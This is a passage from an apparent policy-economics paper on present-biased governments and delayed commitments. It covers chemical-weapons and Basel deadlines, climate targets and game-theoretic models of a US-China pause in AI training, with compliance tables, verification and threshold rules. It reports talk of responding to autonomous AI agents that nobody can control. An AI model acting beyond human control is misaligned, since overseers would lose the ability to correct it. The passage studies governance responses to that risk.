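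Some evidence suggests that firm dates were hard to keep at home. A US law of 1985 ordered destruction of the American stockpile by 1994, and Congress moved that date more than once before the treaty's deadline applied. But the delay eventually ended, and American governments of both parties kept paying for the work after the last permitted date. The other members had decided in 2011, over Iran's objection, to let the late states continue under closer reporting. Suspending the treaty would have released everyone from a ban that most members wanted, so they had little reason to punish the delay.

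**Bank capital.** The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that each member has to write into its own law. In January 2016 it published new rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses on their trading, to take effect on 1 January 2019. In December 2017 it moved the date to 2022, so that banks could build the necessary systems and the Committee could correct problems in the rules. In March 2020 it allowed another year because of the pandemic.

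These were joint postponements, and each had a reason that would also have led a time-consistent regulator to delay. A present-biased regulator could have used the same reasons as an excuse, so the postponements do not show whether the regulators were biased. The obstacles with systems could be overcome by spring 2024, since Canada and Japan were applying the rules by then.

The later European delays have a clearer explanation. The European Commission moved the start of its version to 2026 and then, in June 2025, to 2027, mainly because the United States had not adopted the rules and European banks would have been at a disadvantage. A time-consistent state would also delay if its rival did not act. In the earlier two-state example with returns of 8 and 8, such a state loses 10 by halting and gets back 8 for each state that halts, so it gains 6 overall if both halt but loses 2 if it halts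 alone. States can therefore miss a common date because each is waiting for the others, even if none of them is present-biased.

The three cases differ in who could grant a delay. Textile importers needed the consent of exporters who were waiting for the quotas to end. Holders of chemical weapons needed the consent of other members, who could do little to speed up the weapons' destruction. Under the Basel rules, each jurisdiction could delay on its own. These differences fit the earlier analysis, in which a deadline is safest when a party that wants the obligation met can veto a delay. But cost, the pandemic and rivalry explain most of what happened, and none of the cases isolates the effect of present bias.

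### Long-dated climate targets

Climate policy has produced many more promises with deadlines, most of them still in the future. Sprinz and Tørstad identify time inconsistency and credible commitment as a persistent theme in research from 2009 to 2025. They report that national governments, regions and cities commonly postpone and backload ambition, and that researchers know little about how delay at one level undermines targets at another.

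Vague targets make such delay easier. According to the review, net-zero targets are often unclear about timing, legal status and who is responsible. A government that misses an unclear target is harder to hold to account, so governments risk less by leaving the work to their successors.

A treaty with a distant start date can also do harm before it takes effect, because fossil fuel producers who expect strict limits later may extract more now. Economists call this the Green Paradox. According to the review, high long-term extraction costs, limited short-term capacity and subsidies for renewable energy often weaken the effect in practice. In Harstad and Kessler's model, nobody changes current emissions in anticipation of a treaty, so where the effect is strong, a delayed treaty is worth less than the model implies.

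Opposition to an obligation may also grow as it approaches for reasons unrelated to how governments discount the future. Genovese and Tvinnereim, whom the review cites, studied business support for the European Union's emissions trading system. High-emitting firms supported the lenient early stage more strongly than low-emitting firms did, and opposition grew as the policy became stricter. A government that gave in to that opposition would look present-biased even if it was not. Much recent research explains weak climate policy more by conflict between domestic winners and losers than by free-riding between states.

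That conflict can also keep a policy in place. The review describes a study by Delfgaauw and Swank of Dutch subsidies for household solar panels. Parliament kept the subsidy in 2023, although panels had become cheaper, because many citizens had already invested. No formal commitment was necessary. But in 2024 parliament voted to end the scheme from 2027.

A government can bind its successors more formally by handing decisions to an independent body. Many countries have done this with monetary policy by making their central banks autonomous. It is far less common in climate policy, and even the European Union has no autonomous climate regulator. Sprinz and Tørstad conclude that too little is known about which institutions can bind successors and under what political conditions they last. Most evaluations of climate policy instruments cover only five to fifteen years, which is too short to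 observe a commitment across many changes of government.

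## Coordinated AI pauses

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement between states to temporarily stop training more capable AI systems so that safety research and regulation can catch up. A government that pauses takes much of the loss, in investment or in its lead over rivals, during its own term, while the lower risk mostly benefits later governments. Present bias could therefore affect pauses much as it affects emission cuts. No published model appears to cover pauses between present-biased states, so the calculations below are inferred from the earlier treaty models. Models of AI races tend to leave out present bias. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, has each team decide only once how much safety to give up for speed.

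### When the duties would begin

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt large training runs once in force. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

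This duty would be a burden from the first day, because developers had already passed the limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would also bring AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The halt could last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), likewise proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

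Under a conditional treaty, states sign now but halt AI development only if the systems become dangerous enough. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed such a treaty in 2025. AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

Other proposals are for preparations that would make a later slowdown possible. They include the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

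| Proposal | Duty at the start | When the halt begins | Who pays for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs, admit inspectors | On entry into force | Governments in office at entry into force |
| Conditional treaty | Accept audits | When AI systems cross a danger threshold | Governments in office at that time |
| Preparation | Build up evaluation and verification | No date | Unknown |

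In the earlier two-state example with β = 0.6, a joint halt is worth −0.4 to each government if it starts now and +3.6 if it starts next period. A conditional treaty that triggers the halt either now or next period, with equal probability, is worth +1.6, so both governments would sign it. They would refuse only if the chance of an immediate halt were above 90%.

Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a halt, for reasons unrelated to present bias. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so a pause triggered by a threshold might come too late. Once a dangerous system exists, states would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. But Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt is missing and suggest starting with transparency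 and confidence-building measures, which would move the burdensome duty to halt further into the future.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover responses to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control.

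The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

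China's account is similarly general. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of the reported outcomes limits how companies train or release civilian AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

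A larger group of states has gone further, at least in writing, by endorsing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. The endorsers want companies to test their models before deployment and admit independent evaluators. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

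Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but the American and Chinese leaders did not. The call is not binding, and it does not specify the thresholds that would lead to a meeting if crossed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the text does not explicitly propose a slowdown. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November and presents safety as a foundation for adopting AI more widely.

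A sophisticated present-biased government that wanted a pause would seek a binding duty that starts later. So far, governments have made non-binding statements, which leave their successors free to ignore them. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A government that does not want a pause at any date has no use for a commitment to one, so present bias can only explain the reluctance of governments that would like a pause later.

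### A two-state pause in the treaty model

Suppose that the United States and China agree on a pause, and let restraint mean how far each cuts its AI development below what it would otherwise do. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, which corresponds to a spillover ratio of 1. At that ratio, a deep agreement has at most three members however present-biased the governments are, but a pact between two states is stable. With business as usual at 10 units and b = 1, each state gains 50 per future period by staying in the pact if β = 1, and 125 if β = 0.5.

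The harder question is whether the two states would comply. Let q again be the probability that the other state abandons the agreement after a breach. For two members, a ratio of 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the right side of Harstad and Kessler's compliance condition has to reach 0.5. It is 0.44 at β = 1, 0.58 at β = 0.5 and 0.40 at β = 0.2, so only the moderately biased governments comply. Their payoffs show why:

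| β | Duty of each state | Saved now by a breach | Loss per later period if the other state stops | Loss per later period if it carries on | Expected later loss in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 450 | 225 | −75 | 675 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 4,050 | 810 | −90 | 3,240 |

A negative loss means the government gains by escaping the duty while the other state complies. For time-consistent governments, the possible loss and the possible gain cancel out, so the 50 saved now is a reason to break the pact. Moderately biased governments agree on a stricter duty, so each has more to lose if the other stops complying. Strongly biased governments agree on a duty so strict that the immediate saving outweighs the later loss.

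The pact holds if q is at least 0.56 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 0.5 and 0.60 at β = 0.2. If each breach instead carries its own risk of a response, the required q is 0.11 at β = 1, 0.22 at β = 0.5 and 0.56 at β = 0.2, so in this case present bias only makes compliance harder.

### When the pause is all or nothing

In the table, moderate bias helps only because the two governments agree on a stricter duty. A complete halt cannot be made stricter, so consider two states that either halt for a whole year or do not. Halting costs a state 10 a year, and each state's halt gives both states 8 each a year later. Let δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 as before.

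The result now depends on why governments are biased. Impatient governments discount both the losses and the benefits of later halts, whereas governments that expect to lose office discount only the losses.

| β | Impatience: saved now by a breach | Impatience: expected later loss | Turnover: saved now by a breach | Turnover: expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
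| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 43.2 |

Impatient governments break the pause once β falls below about 0.69. Governments whose bias comes from turnover become more willing to keep it as β falls, because on average they lose less from a continued pause in later years than the governments then in office do. The source of the bias makes no difference in Harstad and Kessler's condition, because the duty in a deep agreement adjusts to β. For an all-or-nothing pause, β alone is not enough to predict compliance.

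### If the race can end

Harstad and Kessler's treaty and the punishment for breaking it both last forever. An AI race might instead end, either because one developer gains a decisive lead or because of a disaster. If the race ends with probability h each year, whatever the two states do, and past compliance no longer matters afterwards, governments discount the future by δ(1 − h) instead of δ.

If the other state is certain to respond to a breach, the discount factor must still exceed 1/(1 + β). If q = 0.5, two states with a spillover ratio of 1 need a discount factor of at least (2 − β)/(2 − β²). The table shows how large h can be when δ = 0.9.

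| β | Lowest discount factor, certain response | Largest yearly h, certain response | Lowest discount factor, q = 0.5 | Largest yearly h, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% | 1.00 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 38% | 0.88 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 26% | 0.86 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 7% | 0.92 | none |

The pact can survive a considerable chance that the race ends if the response is certain, but only a chance of at most about 5% a year if the response is uncertain, even at the most favourable β.

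Developers outside the pact are one source of this risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they estimated, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in almost all other states. The treaty model doesn't include these inducements, so its limit of three members is little evidence of whether they would work. But the model does suggest that the two main members would keep the pact more reliably if outsiders could not overtake them.

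The expected length of the pause matters in the same way. If the two governments see a 10% chance each year that they will agree to lift it, they expect it to last ten years on average, and δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If a response is certain, the pact then needs a β of at least 0.23 instead of 0.11. With q = 0.5, no value of β is enough, and only a pause that states expect to last about 19 years or longer can hold. A known end date would be worse, since a government in the last year has no later cooperation to lose.

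States could offset some of this by responding faster. If they can detect and answer a breach within three months, each period lasts a quarter instead of a year, and δ rises to about 0.97 per period. At β = 0.5 and with a certain response, the pact holds even with a 32% chance each quarter that the race ends, compared with 26% each year before. This assumes that the bias is as strong over a quarter as over a year. A weaker bias over a quarter would make the pact more stable.

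### Where AI differs from emissions

In the treaty model, a state saves the same amount by breaking its duty whether or not the others keep theirs. In an AI race, a state that continues while its rival halts also gains a lead. In the two-state table, a government with β = 0.5 saves 450 by breaching and expects to lose 675 later, so a lead worth more than 225 to it would break the pact. At β = 0.8, the margin is only 22.5, or 20% of the immediate saving. A lead that keeps growing would be worth more than a one-off gain, and the other state might not recover what it had lost even if it resumed its own development.

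The probability q is the chance that the other state both notices a breach and acts on it. If it acts on 80% of the breaches it notices, it has to notice at least 52% of breaches at β = 0.5, 69% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.2. Verification could therefore matter more than present bias.

To raise the chance of detection, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing access to chips and barring anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Restricted research is harder to observe, so they suggest whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

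If a breach ends the race, the other state can no longer punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state that breaches gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later period because cooperation ends. Suppose a breach also has probability h of ending the race before the other state can respond, and the breaching government expects to win in that case and receive 5 in every later period. With δ = 0.9, the government keeps the agreement only if h is below 0.39 when β = 0.5, or below 0.44 when it is time-consistent (β = 1).

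The result changes if the race may end in catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe gives the government 0 in every later period, compared with 3 under cooperation. A government with β = 0.5 that considers catastrophe as likely as victory keeps the agreement at any h. If it puts catastrophe at 10% and victory at 90%, the limit on h is 0.44 instead of 0.39. Even at 10%, a catastrophe that it valued at about −19.5 or lower in each later period would keep it in the agreement at any h. In this example, a government's beliefs about how the race would end affect compliance far more than the difference between β = 0.5 and β = 1.

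Present bias still matters when a government decides alone whether to stop development. Suppose another year of development brings an immediate benefit equal to 5% of the value that a time-consistent government puts on the future. That government would stop if the year carried more than a 5% risk of losing that future value. A government with β = 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 10%, but would want its successors to stop if the risk exceeded 5%.

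The example assumes that the whole cost of a halt, 10, comes immediately. Scher and colleagues list forgone AI capabilities, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets, and these costs would come at different times. A government gives up most of the benefits of future models only when those models would have appeared. If half of the cost came a year later, the joint halt in the β = 0.6 example would be worth +1.6 today instead of −0.4, so both governments would accept an immediate start. Each would still gain 2 by waiting, compared with 4 when the whole cost is immediate.

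Investors, however, react when they expect a halt, even if it begins years later, so a treaty signed today could lower the share prices of AI companies immediately. The signing government would then bear a loss that the delayed start was supposed to spare it. If that loss exceeded 3.6 in the example, the government would refuse even a halt that began next period.

The governments in Washington and Beijing probably differ in how likely they are to stay in power. With Δ = 0.4, as in the earlier example, β is 0.8 for a party with an even chance of holding office and 0.98 for one with a 95% chance. These values are illustrative for Washington and Beijing respectively, since nobody has measured β for either government.

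An intermediate step in Harstad and Kessler's compliance proof shows how the difference would affect a common duty. With business as usual at 10 units, q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a ratio of 1, the government with β = 0.8 would keep a duty of up to 25.4 units, and the one with β = 0.98 would keep only up to 19.5, so a common duty could be no higher than 19.5. The more secure government has the lower limit because it gains less from binding its successors. If each breach carries its own risk of a response, the limits rise to about 33.5 and 27 units.

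In American politics, too, a party's view of timing could depend on whether it is in office. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on her colleagues to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and said that this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. In the earlier turnover example with Δ = 0.8, an immediate pause would be worth −0.4 to the party in power but +7.6 to the opposition, because the opposition counts the cost of 10 as only 2. The model predicts that the opposition would stop favoring an immediate start if it took office. But Democrats may simply see greater danger in AI, and only their conduct in government could distinguish between the two explanations.

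Trump's remark to Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge", suggested that good relations depend on the two men staying in power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* discusses the meeting in the context of the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Under the turnover theory, a government that became less sure of staying in office would have more reason to bind its successors, provided it wanted the restraint at all.

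### Postponing a pause at the threshold

A conditional treaty leaves the burden of halting to whichever governments are in office when AI systems cross the threshold. In the β = 0.6 example, both states would then want to postpone the halt together. They could agree to raise the threshold, or they could keep it and dispute the test results, which would be plausible because there are no reliable ways to predict dangerous capabilities.

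A state that is behind in AI would have a reason to delay a pause even if it were not present-biased, because an immediate halt would freeze its rival's lead. A short delay could therefore suit both states, since the leader would rather not bear the burden of pausing now and the other hopes to catch up.

However, postponing an AI pause may also be dangerous. Suppose that one period's delay adds a risk r of a catastrophe whose loss is V, and that halting costs k. With δ = 1, a government prefers to halt now instead of next period if

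rV > k(1 − β)/β

A government halts now only if the expected loss from waiting exceeds 0.25 times the cost of the halt at β = 0.8, 0.67 times at β = 0.6, and 4 times at β = 0.2. When a delay adds one percentage point of risk, a government with β = 0.6 halts now if the catastrophe would be at least 67 times as costly as the halt. Anyone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility would put the cost of catastrophe far higher than that. A government that postponed a pause under these conditions would therefore be extremely present-biased, sceptical of the danger or unwilling to trust its rival, and the last two seem more likely.

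Who can change the threshold also matters. Scher and colleagues would give control of their treaty to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. They would allow changes to the FLOP limits after the treaty takes effect, and they want few states to have a say over changes so that the treaty can respond quickly. This would let the two states that give up the most under a pause postpone it together, with nobody in a position to object.

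States without leading AI companies would be better at protecting the limit, since they share the danger and would lose less from a halt. Many of the governments that endorsed the call for control in September have no leading AI companies. They could hold a veto over any loosening of the limits, while the council could still tighten them quickly. Changes to the threshold could also require a long notice period, but this works only if the members vote before they know that a model is about to cross the threshold.

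With a limit on computing power, members could postpone without a vote by leaving the limit unchanged. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what now takes 10²⁴. A cap that stayed at 10²⁴ would therefore become looser every year unless the ban on research stopped this progress. A treaty could counter this by lowering the cap automatically each year, so that members who wanted a looser limit would have to vote for it openly.
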